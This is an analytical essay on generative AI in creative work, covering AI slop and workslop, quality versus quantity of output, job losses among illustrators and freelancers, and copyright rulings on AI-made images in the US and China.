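Su mocks the use of "taste" to mean "whatever the current AI isn't able to do for you". No experiment can settle whether AI has taste in that sense, because the meaning changes with every new model. Nor can an experiment settle whether irony requires a self. It could test whether readers can tell a model's camp from a person's, but even if they couldn't, anyone who believes that a machine only imitates irony could go on believing it.

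## When is it right to put quality before speed of output?

A designer who can pick her best logo, with or without an AI judge, still has to decide how many others to release. Advocates of taste recommend releasing fewer, better pieces, partly because average work earns little once anyone can make it.

*Now Entering* (Horwath, 2026) describes a copywriter whose AI agents draft newsletters, proposals and emails for him to check. Competitors' agents do similar tasks using the same few language models. Horwath, who directs AI operations at a creative technology company, says it is almost as if every firm had hired the same employee. Customers then have little reason to pay one firm more than another. *Taste Is the New Capital* (Bowler, 2026) similarly argues that a glut of average work in marketing is making cultural judgement the scarcest asset. This reasoning explains why average work gets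 cheaper, but better work won't necessarily be profitable.

Weak work can also damage its maker's reputation. The creative director Orlando Ruiz told Adobe Design that in an era when people ship things in five minutes, "you cannot really survive without an educated point of view". The same article cites Toys "R" Us, which showed a brand film made with OpenAI's video model Sora at the Cannes Lions advertising festival in 2024. Some critics called it "soulless AI slop", though their criticism isn't evidence that the company's sales fell.

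Better evidence comes from offices, where researchers have studied "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Fortune (2025) reports that about half of the employees surveyed thought less of the creativity, ability or reliability of colleagues who sent it. A third told teammates about it, and people became less willing to work with the sender again. These are people's own accounts of documents that annoyed them, so they probably describe the worst cases.

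### What a weak piece costs other people

Suppose an author spends an hour producing a poor novel with AI, and 10,000 shoppers each spend two seconds reading its title. Together, the shoppers lose about five and a half hours. The author loses none of that time, so she has no reason to consider it when deciding whether to publish. Economists call such a loss an externality. In an interview with Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, the economist Christian Catalini applies the idea to unchecked AI output in general, where firms keep the gains and everyone shares the losses.

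*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers et al., 2026) lists three typical features of AI slop: it looks competent on the surface, it takes little effort to make, and it suits mass production. Because slop looks competent, readers have to get further into a piece before they can tell that it is worthless.

At work, people can't always ignore poor AI output. The researchers who introduced the term workslop wrote that it "transfers the effort from creator to receiver" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Workslop*, a representative survey of 962 American desk workers, found that 38 per cent had received it and spent about 3.4 hours a month dealing with it, and that 52.7 per cent admitted to sending some.

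Fortune puts the cost of workslop at $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures fit together only if about 40 per cent of the staff bear the cost, since $186 a month for all 10,000 would come to $22 million a year. Much of that cost would also exist without AI. In AB magazine's *Stop the workslop*, Alex Liebscher, one of the researchers, says employees spend nearly two hours on each instance, about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. If the sender saves half an hour and each recipient loses 20 minutes, the firm gains ten minutes when the document goes to one colleague but loses 70 when it goes to five.

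People don't send this work only out of laziness. Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026), in *Why People Create AI “Workslop”*, blame overloaded staff and vague orders to use AI. One executive told them that "Quantity and 'use of AI' is prized more than quality and effectiveness." They found that employees who felt competent with AI and in control of it were half as likely to create workslop. (Robichaux runs BetterUp, a coaching company, so he has an interest in training as the remedy.)

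If senders disclosed their AI use, it would help recipients decide how carefully to read. But *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less and seemed less competent, so senders have a reason to hide it.

Platforms can reduce the burden on others by limiting uploads. In September 2023, Amazon's self-publishing service, KDP, cut the number of new titles a user could create to three a day. Publishers Weekly's *KDP will limit daily number of new titles* reports that Amazon had not yet seen a spike in publishing but said the change would "help protect against abuse". Amazon confirmed the number to the Authors Guild and said it might adjust the limit. KDP's current help page, *Create a Book*, mentions a limit without giving a number and says that people who publish many titles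 can request an exception.

A limit of three books a day allows 1,095 a year, so an author who releases 200 AI-assisted novels in a year stays far below it. Amazon's monthly releases tripled despite the limit. A cap this high may stop automated spam, but it doesn't push ordinary authors to choose quality. A fee for each title would make every author consider whether a book was worth releasing, but it would burden a poor first-time novelist more than a profitable content farm.

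### Why release more?

The psychologist Dean Simonton spent two decades studying the careers of outstanding creators. His equal-odds rule, as *Not Quite Equal Odds* states it, is that the number of successful ideas is proportional to the number of ideas a person produces. If each work has a probability p of becoming a hit, then

expected hits from N works = pN, and the chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

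If each piece has a 5 per cent chance of being a hit, a composer who writes 20 pieces can expect one hit and has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one. A composer who writes 100 can expect five and is almost certain to get at least one. Her average piece is no better, but she has made more attempts.

Kozbelt (2004), in *Creativity Over the Lifespan in Classical Composers*, found that the numbers of major and minor works tended to rise and fall together over the lives of 18 eminent composers. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019), which covers film, music, literature and science, builds on earlier findings that a person's biggest hit comes at a random point in their career. Someone who releases less to protect their reputation may therefore be giving up their best work without knowing it.

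Simonton argues in *Scientific Creativity* that an idea's creative value is the product of its originality, usefulness and surprise. If each is scored from 0 to 1, an idea that scores 0.9 on all three has a value of 0.73. If its usefulness falls to 0.1, its value falls to 0.08, even though its average score is still 0.63. Most ideas fail on at least one quality, so very good ones are rare, and anyone who wants more of them must risk more failures.

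The rule describes people who were already prolific, so it doesn't imply that a composer who doubles her output by spending half as long on each piece will get twice as many hits. If her hit rate falls from 5 per cent to below 2.5 per cent, she will have fewer. The measure of success matters too. *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity* explains that some researchers add up the citations to all of a scientist's papers, while others use the average per paper. The total tends to rise with every extra paper even if the papers get no better, so only the average shows whether prolific scientists do better work.

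The equal-odds rule also allows for differences in taste. *Strict Equal Odds* distinguishes the basic rule from a stricter version in which every creator has the same hit rate. Under the basic rule, one composer could have five hits in 100 pieces and another fifteen, as long as prolific composers in general had no higher or lower hit rate than others. *Not Quite Equal Odds* adds that the link between the quantity and quality of ideas depends on openness to experience, a personality trait.

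The best-known story in favour of quantity comes from *Art & Fear*, a book by the photographers David Bayles and Ted Orland. A ceramics teacher tells half of his class that he will grade them only on the total weight of their pots, with fifty pounds earning an A. The other half need to make only one pot, but it has to be perfect. All the best pots come from the students graded by weight, who have learned from their mistakes while the others theorised about perfection.

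The writer Austin Kleon looked into the story's origin when he noticed that James Clear's *Atomic Habits* sets it in a photography class. Clear had emailed Orland in 2016, and Orland replied that the story was true, "allowing for some literary license". But he said the teacher was Jerry Uelsmann, who used the scheme to motivate beginning photography students at the University of Florida. Orland and Bayles changed the photographs to pots because they wanted their book to cover more than their own medium.

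The story about the pottery class is weak evidence. The teacher divided the class by where they sat, nobody judged the work blind, and the account reached readers through a friend who admits to embellishing it. The students graded on quality also hardly made anything, so the story compares students who practiced with students who barely did. That is a good argument for making a lot of pots, but it doesn't show that a potter should sell all of them.

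Volume also lets creators see how an audience reacts, which they can't learn any other way. In the same Farsight interview, Catalini tells young workers to ship a version of something, find out what is wrong with it and ship another. He also dismisses taste as "mostly cope" when people rely on it to protect their jobs. His advice to ship is consistent with his warning about unchecked output if the first versions go to a few people who know they are testing something.

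### Drafts, revisions and releases

The two sides often disagree less than they seem to, because "more" can mean more private drafts, more revisions of one piece or more public releases. The pottery story is about practice and drafts, while the complaints about workslop and the Toys "R" Us film are about work released to an audience, which can be a single colleague. A designer who is good at judging her own work can accept both arguments by drawing a hundred logos and showing her client only the best.

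But the equal-odds rule also applies to releases, because its evidence includes the papers that scientists published, even the ones that failed. Whether to release less is therefore open to disagreement, and the answer depends on the maker's taste. Suppose a songwriter has fifty finished songs, two of which would be hits. If she releases all fifty, she gets both hits. If she releases five at random, she gets 0.2 hits on average. If her favourite five are three times as likely to be hits as her average song, she gets 0.6, so she gives up 1.4 hits by holding back the other 45. That is worthwhile only if releasing the weaker songs would drive away enough listeners to outweigh the lost hits. If she could spot both hits in advance, she would lose neither by being selective.

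The advice to release less is therefore most useful to people who already judge well. Others can get some of the benefit of a release by trying their work on a small audience first. If the songwriter plays all fifty songs to 200 fans, she uses up some of their patience but learns which songs deserve a wider release.

### Do buyers reward extra care?

More revisions take time, and AI changes how much that time achieves. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) asked 219 professional and student artists to illustrate two passages from novels. The artists had 150 minutes for each picture and could win prizes of up to 10,000 yuan. Everyone drew the first picture without AI, and 168 could use an image generator for the second. Experts scored the finished pictures and snapshots taken every 15 minutes, without knowing who had used AI.

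Pictures made with AI averaged 53 points out of 100 after 15 minutes, a score that took an hour to reach without it. But the AI-assisted pictures had almost stopped improving by the end of the first hour, while those made without AI kept improving for two hours. Among artists who used the full 150 minutes, the two groups' pictures were about equally good. Access to AI cut the average working time by 24 minutes. It also raised final quality by 0.15 standard deviations, but that increase could be due to chance.

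In the AI group, 36 per cent produced a worse second picture, and most of these people had also stopped sooner. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a choice to sacrifice quality for time, which is probably too strong. An artist's scores vary from one picture to the next, and in the AI group the correlation between first and second scores was only 0.13. With an average gain of 0.15 standard deviations, chance alone would leave about 45 per cent of people with a lower second score. Time spent with AI also had almost no relation to final quality, so people lost little by stopping early. The combined pattern of time and quality did differ from the control group's, so AI changed how people worked, but they may have stopped because they could see that more work wasn't helping. The participants were also young, and only about a quarter had ever held a full-time job in art or design.

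Nobody in this experiment competed against AI in a market, so it can't show whether buyers reward quality. Chen and colleagues still conclude that firms will have to choose between the very best work and "good enough" work. Anything in between takes many more hours than a quick AI picture and looks only slightly better.

*Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), a model of academic publishing, describes a similar temptation. When AI makes papers easier to polish, authors spend more of their effort on polish and less on substance. But AI can also make good ideas easier to carry out, which encourages substance, so easier writing doesn't always lead to weaker papers.

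Audiences value work less when they believe AI made it. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, review several experiments. On TikTok, labels disclosing AI content reduced engagement. People were less willing to share news headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. They also liked the same artwork more when they believed a human had made it than when it had an AI label.

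*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) describes experiments by Brüns and Meißner in which disclosing AI use made people think worse of a brand, mainly because it seemed less authentic. The effect was stronger when AI had fully replaced human work than when it had assisted. Another study the paper cites found that disclosure doesn't always reduce trust. With voice cloning, for example, the tool's usefulness may matter more. In the paper's own model, mandatory labels can backfire once AI work becomes very good, because the stigma discourages people from making it.

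The labelled and unlabelled pictures were identical, so people were responding to their origin, not their quality. A studio that wants to profit from its work being made by humans needs buyers to believe that it is, and they can't easily check. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, found that people correctly identified AI content 58 per cent of the time, not much better than guessing. They did best with voices and worst with text, and evaluators often thought AI documents were better than human ones.

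Audiences may not penalise AI work that isn't labelled. Wu, Ng and colleagues used an AI-text detector to score 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1, then compared posts by the same author. Posts that scored 0.1 higher got 1.5 per cent more reactions and comments. Authors whose scores rose over time got 5.6 per cent more engagement per post and posted 10.7 per cent more often, for about 17 per cent more engagement in total. This may be because ambitious authors used more AI and promoted themselves harder at the same time.

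Post length explained about 60 per cent of the relationship between AI and engagement on LinkedIn, and having fewer web links explained another third. Posts that asked for comments also got more of them. An author can make all these changes without having anything better to say, so readers weren't necessarily rewarding better writing.

Kim and colleagues also found that illustrations on Pixiv got fewer bookmarks after an image generator launched. Comic artists' uploads fell less than illustrators' did, because a comic needs a consistent style from panel to panel. In another summary of the study, they report that creators whose work had a notable human touch benefited from the launch. Viewers seem to have rewarded something AI did badly or couldn't offer, though a visible human touch isn't the same as better work.

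### A handbag maker and an advertisement tester

Whether to release more work depends on how unequal the rewards are, how much harm a bad release does, how soon the maker gets feedback, and whether the audience can tell good work from bad.

When rewards are very unequal and nobody can predict the hits, it helps to produce more. On LinkedIn, the median post got 66 reactions and 5 comments, while the top 1 per cent got at least 5,074 reactions and comments combined. If every post had the same 1 per cent chance of reaching that level, posting weekly for a year would give someone a 41 per cent chance of reaching it at least once, and posting daily would give them a 97 per cent chance. But unequal rewards can also favour quality. If clients all hire whichever studio is slightly better than the rest, a studio gains more from one excellent piece than from ten good ones.

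A luxury handbag maker has strong reasons to release little. Suppose a good advertising campaign adds $400,000 to its profits, while a weak one costs it $600,000 because some customers stop thinking of the brand as special. Campaigns made quickly are good half the time, so they lose $100,000 each on average, and releasing more of them would increase the total loss. Spending another $50,000 per campaign on drafts, revisions and outside judges raises the chance of a good one to 80 per cent, for an average gain of $150,000 after the extra spending.

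Speed can be the better choice when failure is cheap. If a weak campaign cost only $100,000, each quick campaign would be worth $150,000 on average and each careful one $250,000. Two quick campaigns would be worth more than one careful one, provided the second didn't bore customers who had seen the first.

The luxury brand also gets slow feedback, so it could take years to notice that customers have lost respect for it. Its customers pay partly for authenticity. They may not be able to spot AI in an advertisement, but the experiments on disclosure suggest that they would mind finding out. The brand therefore has good reason to use AI for private drafts and to keep people involved in the final work.

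Someone who tests online advertisements for an ordinary shop is in almost the opposite position. Suppose 1 per cent of viewers click on an average advertisement, and true click rates vary between versions with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. She makes 20 versions and shows each 10,000 times. The random error in each measured rate is then about 0.1 percentage points, so the test works like a chooser with r = 0.89. The winner's true click rate averages about 1.33 per cent, compared with about 1.04 per cent if she had relied on her own judgement at r = 0.1. Over the next five million views, she gets nearly 15,000 more clicks by testing.

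The 19 losing advertisements stop running after 10,000 views each, and few people will remember them. Faster production helps her because she can test more versions, and the audience does most of the screening.

Testing works less well when clicks are rare. In Ju and Aral's field test, only about 0.14 per cent of views led to a click. At that rate, with the same relative spread between versions, a test with 10,000 views per version would do as well as a chooser with r = 0.6. Raising r back to 0.89 would take more than 70,000 views per version, so it would be worth screening out weak versions first. The shop should still check every version for false claims and copied images, because one lawsuit could cost more than the extra clicks are worth.

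## Who gains and who loses among creative workers?

A shop that tests twenty AI-made versions of an advertisement still needs somebody to decide what to test, but it may no longer need the person who used to draw its advertisements. But executives at a Fortune event in late 2025 expected creative workers to keep their jobs and become "directors" who manage AI agents, according to *Creative workers won't be replaced by AI* (Nolan, 2025).

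If they are right, there should be more work for people who decide what to make and less for people who carry out those decisions. So far there is much more evidence of the losses than of the gains.

### Jobs and job postings

Politano (2026) reports in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* that America's creative industries have lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the past year. Film and television lost more than 100,000, nearly a third of their total, and publishing lost more than 70,000. The only similar falls came in the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

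Politano says it is extremely difficult to prove how much of this is due to AI. Hollywood companies have merged and moved production abroad, audiences have turned to social media, and newspapers and magazines have been cutting jobs for decades. He thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every digital branch of the arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing. But much the same pattern would appear if viewers were swapping television for homemade videos, and live venues were still recovering from the pandemic when the four years began. The totals also include everyone in an industry, even its accountants and electricians, so they don't measure employment among directors in particular.

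Job postings are a better guide to occupations. Bloomberry's *What impact is AI having on the job market?* reports that postings overall fell by 8 per cent in 2025. AIgazine's *AI Job Market Shock as Creative Roles Decline* repeats its figures for creative work, where postings fell by 33 per cent for computer graphics artists and by 28 per cent each for photographers and writers. But postings for compliance specialists fell by 29 per cent, which image generators can't explain, so a fall of this size may have other causes. Bloomberry also found much stronger demand for senior leaders than for middle managers, which fits the executives' prediction, although the finding covers leaders in every industry.

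The most optimistic figures come from Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026), which found that American job postings for creative professionals were higher than six months earlier. Adobe concludes that AI is redistributing work instead of replacing people. But Adobe sells AI tools to creative professionals, and six months is too short to distinguish a trend from a temporary rise. Mediabistro's *The Design Job Market Is Healing, Kind Of* also describes a slow recovery in design hiring after the technology industry's layoffs, but says junior roles are disappearing.

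### Work on freelance platforms

Freelance platforms allow a cleaner test, because researchers can compare jobs that AI does well with jobs it does badly, before and after a new tool comes out. If clients' budgets shrink, they should post fewer jobs of both kinds, so any extra fall in the jobs AI does well probably comes from AI. Suppose postings for jobs that AI does badly fall from 100 to 90, while postings for writing fall from 100 to 71. Writing has then fallen by about 21 per cent relative to the other jobs, because 71 is about 79 per cent of 90.

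*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that Demirci and colleagues found a fall of that size in writing and coding jobs, and a 17 per cent fall in image-creation jobs. The comparison removes the effect of a general slump, but not the effect of a cut in advertising budgets that mainly hits copywriters and illustrators, so AI may account for somewhat less of the fall than these figures suggest.

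Translators lost work too. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand fell most for short jobs. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, reports that translators' earnings fell without much change in their prices, so the drop seems to have come mostly from fewer assignments.

A good rating evidently gave freelancers little protection from image generators. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* reports that these tools reduced the work and earnings of even high-quality freelancers in artistic professions. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites suggestive evidence that top-rated freelancers lost the most, though *AI and jobs* notes that the losses among high-quality workers were not always statistically significant. But clients also give high ratings for punctuality and politeness. A highly rated freelancer may therefore have ordinary taste, so these losses don't settle whether good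 judgement offers protection.

In fields where AI complements the work, such as machine learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. The executives predicted this pattern for creative work, but it appeared among people who build AI systems.

Freelancers can use AI heavily and still expect it to replace them. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Twenty-one used AI, 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand, and 13 were in both groups. Mostafizur Rahman, who designs graphics and edits video, said a logo that used to take three to five days now takes AI 15 minutes at most. He and his competitors all have the same tool, so the time it saves gives none of them an advantage.

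### Lost commissions

Surveys by trade bodies show bigger losses, but probably exaggerate them because of how they recruit respondents. Britain's Association of Illustrators surveyed 549 illustrators in 2026, and 46 per cent had lost work because a client chose AI, up from 32 per cent in 2025. The Beijing News (2026) reports that more than half had earned less from illustration over the past 12 months, and that 22 per cent had lost more than half of this income. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the amount, about a quarter put their loss at £10,000 or more.

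The Association of Illustrators opens its survey form, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, by describing reduced fees and unauthorised use of artists' work, and says it is important that decision-makers understand what is happening. Illustrators who had lost work therefore had more reason to fill it in. The survey also asked whether people had ever lost work to AI, so the share answering yes would tend to rise each year even if illustrators lost no more commissions to AI than before. The association warns that a weak economy and a long squeeze on creative budgets have also hurt illustrators.

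Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports that about 600 of the Association of Photographers' 3,000 members responded in 2026. The share of all members who had lost work could therefore be anywhere from about 12 per cent, if none of the other 2,400 had, to 92 per cent, if all of them had. The true figure is presumably well inside that range, but the survey can't narrow it much.

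In Japan, about 12 per cent of creative professionals said AI had reduced their income over the past year, and 2.7 per cent had lost more than half of it. These figures come from an online survey with 24,991 responses, described in The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. The sample is large but may still be unrepresentative. Part of the contrast with Britain arises because the surveys asked different questions. An illustrator who lost one commission and replaced it with another would count as a loser in the British survey but not in the Japanese one, which asked about income.

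In January 2024, the Society of Authors invited its 12,500 members and other authors to answer a survey. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 36 per cent of translators had already lost work to AI, compared with 26 per cent of illustrators. More recently, the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 39 per cent of British novelists said AI had reduced their income. Part of that loss came from other jobs that support their fiction, so a novelist can lose income to AI even if her book sales don't fall.

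There is less evidence about musicians' earnings. Particle News' *UK creatives unveil AI report urging statutory licensing* says nearly three quarters of British musicians regard unregulated AI as a threat to their living, but that figure doesn't measure lost earnings. For film and games, *Dream machine* (2026) lists the roles it considers most at risk, including concept artists who draw variations, junior 3D modellers and storyboard artists on routine commercials. The list is one observer's account and doesn't count the jobs lost.

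### When the client becomes the director

The illustrators' survey suggests that clients may take over the creative direction, which the executives assumed would go to designers who stop drawing. Of the illustrators who responded, 62 per cent had received AI images in a client's brief or mood board, and 36 per cent had been hired to copy, alter or redraw AI images. In these jobs, the client had already chosen the subject, the composition and often the style, so AI has left the illustrator with less say in the creative direction.

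Clients also want to pay less for such work. In the same survey, 31 per cent of illustrators had faced pressure to lower their fees and 27 per cent had faced shorter deadlines.

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models why pay might fall, using a setting in which employers bundle tasks into jobs and a job's wage depends on its most expert task. Suppose inventing a picture takes skill worth $60 an hour and correcting one takes skill worth $25. An illustrator who does both earns $60 for every hour. If the client invents the picture with AI, the illustrator only corrects it, and the job pays $25 an hour even though she is as skilled as before.

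In the same model, automation can also help workers by broadening their jobs, if the machine works well only when its operator knows the background to the job. An illustrator who has drawn a magazine's characters for ten years, for example, may know things about them that its editor would struggle to put in a prompt. If anyone can use the AI without such knowledge, the job is more likely to split.

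### Seniors, juniors and stars

Studies of the wider labour market reviewed in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) differ on whether AI has hurt beginners most. One found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other workers after ChatGPT's release. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment in firms that adopted AI, mostly because the firms hired fewer juniors. But Iscenko and Millet found that postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. The fall began months before ChatGPT appeared, so something else must have started it.

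These findings can be reconciled. If a firm halves its hiring at every level, most of its senior designers keep their jobs, but half the graduates it would have hired that year don't get in. Junior employment then falls faster than senior employment, even though the firm cut postings for both by the same proportion. This would hurt young people whether the firm cut hiring because of AI or high interest rates.

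None of this research focuses on creative work. *Dream machine* argues that AI is removing junior production and copywriting roles more than senior roles that depend on judgement, and Mediabistro describes the same pattern in design hiring. *Dream machine* also includes in-house AI specialists at companies outside the AI industry among those losing roles, which might surprise advocates of AI skills. Learning to use AI early didn't protect these specialists, perhaps because their colleagues soon learned too.

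An established name may protect creative workers better than seniority does. The surge of new books on Amazon had no detectable effect on the most-read titles, so a novelist with loyal readers probably has less to fear than one whose readers would accept any decent thriller.

Money and social position also matter. *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* (Foley, 2026) describes a survey which found that more than half of creatives use AI, with higher adoption among those who can "afford to take the risk". In the British survey, 60 per cent of illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work to AI, compared with 36 per cent of the others. Marginalised illustrators may have depended more on the small, cheap commissions that clients now give to AI, but the survey didn't test this.

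### Can more orders save the team?

Whether designers can become directors depends largely on how much more work clients order. Suppose an agency with two directors and eight designers makes 100 campaigns a year. AI lets two designers do the work of eight, but the directors still need as much time for each campaign. Everyone earns the same salary, and the agency passes its savings on to clients.

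| | Campaigns a year | Directors | Designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 2 | 8 |
| With AI, same orders | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| With AI, same total spending | 250 | 5 | 5 |
| With AI, enough orders to keep every designer | 400 | 8 | 8 |

The executives' prediction comes true in the third row. Clients spend as much as before and get two and a half times as many campaigns. Nobody loses a job, and three designers become directors. If clients want only 100 campaigns, six designers leave and nobody gets promoted. Those six may then apply for the two directors' jobs, which would push down directors' pay.

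The table leaves out the cost of AI and assumes that any designer can direct and that directors get no faster. If AI judges did half of the directors' screening and checking, the agency would need fewer directors in every row. Tools that relieve the bottleneck help clients, but they can also take work from people whose skill is valuable because it is scarce.

The evidence on demand is mixed. Demand grew on the stock-image site, but people who kept working as before did not benefit. Employment in American media has fallen overall, so any extra demand has not offset the job losses from AI and other causes. Adobe's job postings, however, have risen. A good test would track spending and staffing at the same agencies for several years, including how many people moved from drawing to directing.

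### What if people liked the drawing?

A designer who chose her career because she liked drawing loses part of what the job gave her when she spends her days reviewing AI logos instead. Employment figures don't measure this loss, because she still has her job and salary.

Economists often treat effort as something workers dislike but accept for pay. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) studies people who enjoy some of their tasks and do extra work on them unpaid. An employer who pays by the hour can set a price for the whole mix of tasks, or pay for a minimum amount of time on each and let workers add more. In the model, the employer pays the same wages under either contract for any division of time that both can produce, so the unpaid extra time does not save money in those cases.

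A problem arises when a worker does more of a task than her employer wants. Suppose a studio wants a designer to draw for one hour a day, but she likes drawing enough to do it for three. Paying for a minimum of one hour can't stop her, but handing the drawing to AI can. Gans calls this a containment motive for automation. A studio might therefore automate a task partly because the designer enjoys it. In the model, a salary that carefully prices the whole bundle of tasks removes this motive. Gans also points out that two jobs with the same payroll can involve different hours and tasks, so pay data alone would not show the change.

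In *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026), workers care about producing something useful and about knowing that the result depends on them. A convincing machine can weaken that sense of being needed even if the employer never uses the machine. Suppose a designer earns $50,000 and would give up $6,000 of it to keep the sense that her client's logo depends on her. A developer then publicly demonstrates a logo generator, and that sense is now worth only $2,000 to her.

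If wages adjust fully, the studio has to pay her $54,000 to keep the job as attractive as before. A machine that does the same work for $53,000 would have cost more than she did before the demonstration, but now it costs less. If her pay rises by only $1,000, she keeps her job but is $3,000 worse off. Developers can therefore profit from demonstrating a machine before they license it, even if its quality hasn't improved, because the demonstration can make people more expensive to employ.

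Gans's papers are theoretical, and the evidence on satisfaction is thin. The Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* reports that artists who often use AI are more satisfied with their jobs but also more burned out. Much of this link disappears when researchers account for lasting differences between people, so demanding jobs may attract both AI users and people who burn out. The artists mostly used AI for early ideas, drafts and learning, which is very different from checking finished AI pictures all day.

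Who decides how to use AI may matter more than how often people use it. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), 61 per cent of about 360 artists reported disruption to their employment or business. Pressure to use AI often came from their bosses, and many artists described tension over it. Some found the public's enthusiasm for AI pictures demoralising, and others worried about having to prove that their work was human-made. One artist now records most drawing sessions as evidence.

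### Can a director own the result?

A photographer can sell the same picture to five magazines because copyright lets her stop a sixth from copying it. A creative director needs copyright in what the AI made under her direction if she wants to sell it the same way.

In the United States, an artist usually can't copyright a picture generated by AI. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concluded that prompts alone do not make a user the author. Copyright can still protect a person's creative selection, arrangement or modification of AI material.

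Kristina Kashtanova wrote the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and made its pictures by prompting Midjourney. According to a Verge report reposted by TechYes, the US Copyright Office upheld Kashtanova's registration for the text and for the selection and arrangement of words and pictures, but cancelled it for the pictures. Reprinting the comic would therefore infringe the copyright, but copying a single picture from it probably wouldn't.

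So the U.S. Copyright Office protects choices about how to combine several pieces, but not the choice of one favourite from many. Jason Allen is challenging that position in a Colorado federal court after the office refused to register his picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. The picture won the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, and Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* says he refined it through more than 600 prompts. In its January 2026 brief, the office says that Midjourney generated an array of images and Allen "selected his favorite among the results", then modestly revised it with Photoshop and upscaling software (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026).

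Allen compares Midjourney to a camera, Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports, and the comparison has a serious precedent. In the nineteenth century, a company that had copied a photograph of Oscar Wilde argued that photographs came from a machine and had no human author. The Supreme Court disagreed and called the photograph a product of the photographer's "intellectual invention", according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. But a photographer who poses a sitter and arranges the light largely determines what the picture will show. The Copyright Office replies that Midjourney, not Allen, created the expression he wants to own.

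Under the office's position, Allen could still register part of the work. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026) explains that applicants can register their own contributions (here, his edits) if they clearly limit the claim to them. Both sides have finished their written arguments, and the law firm McBrayer expected a decision by the third quarter of 2026. According to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), the court had not ruled by 7 July.

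On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Stephen Thaler's appeal, leaving in place a ruling that an AI system can't be an author (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). That doesn't settle Allen's case, because Allen says that he is the author himself. The same question of authorship will come up over works that took much less effort than his. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes a legal fight over Tung Tung Sahur, an internet character somebody made with seven prompts.

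China's courts have been more willing to protect a user's taste. In 2023 Li made a picture with Stable Diffusion and posted it online, and Liu used it to illustrate her poetry. China Justice Observer's *Landmark Ruling* (2024) reports that the Beijing Internet Court ruled in Li's favor. The court pointed to Li's choice of prompts and settings and said the picture reflected his "aesthetic choice and personal judgment", according to The Decoder's *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI-generated image*.

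Later rulings have made that protection harder to get. Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright* reports that a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect images made only by entering prompts. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* describes a decision the Beijing court announced in September 2025 about a picture of a cat pendant. A claimant must now explain the thinking behind the work, produce the prompts, and show how they selected and changed the results, so a director in Beijing has reason to keep her drafts.

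Chinese law can strongly protect AI work that has enough human input. A criminal court in Guangzhou gave two people suspended prison sentences for recording and reselling more than 1,700 videos that included AI-made short dramas. Mondaq's *China Court Decision on AI Copyright Creation and Copying* says the court relied on the makers' original scripts, plot outlines and detailed prompts.

### Selling hours or selling pictures

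Without copyright, a director can still sell her time. Suppose she spends a day directing an AI picture and charges a magazine $500. If she owns the copyright, she can license the picture to four more magazines at the same price and earn $2,500 for the day's work. If nobody owns it, those four can copy the picture from the first magazine for free. A contract might stop the first magazine from sharing the file, but it doesn't bind others who find the picture in print.

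According to the bottleneck argument, an artist's choice is the valuable part of AI-assisted work. American copyright law protects her least when that choice is all she contributed. She can strengthen her claim by writing text, combining several pictures or redrawing parts of them, so the law rewards some of the execution that AI was supposed to make unimportant. Politano says media companies keep quiet about their use of AI partly to protect their copyrights.

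Logos are a partial exception. Trade mark law protects signs that identify a business, whoever or whatever drew them, so a bank with an AI-generated logo can stop a rival from using a confusingly similar one. But the protection belongs to the bank because it uses the logo in trade, and the designer who picked the logo gets none.

The philosophical definition of an author may differ from the legal one. In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (2026) argues that a person is an author only if their reasons shape how the work develops and they can reject the system's direction and change course. Making the final choice or writing many prompts is not enough. By that standard, a designer who picks one logo from a hundred is a selector rather than an author. Someone who used 600 prompts to work out what they wanted might qualify as an author, even if the Copyright Office would still not recognize them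 as one.

### Licences, labels and contracts

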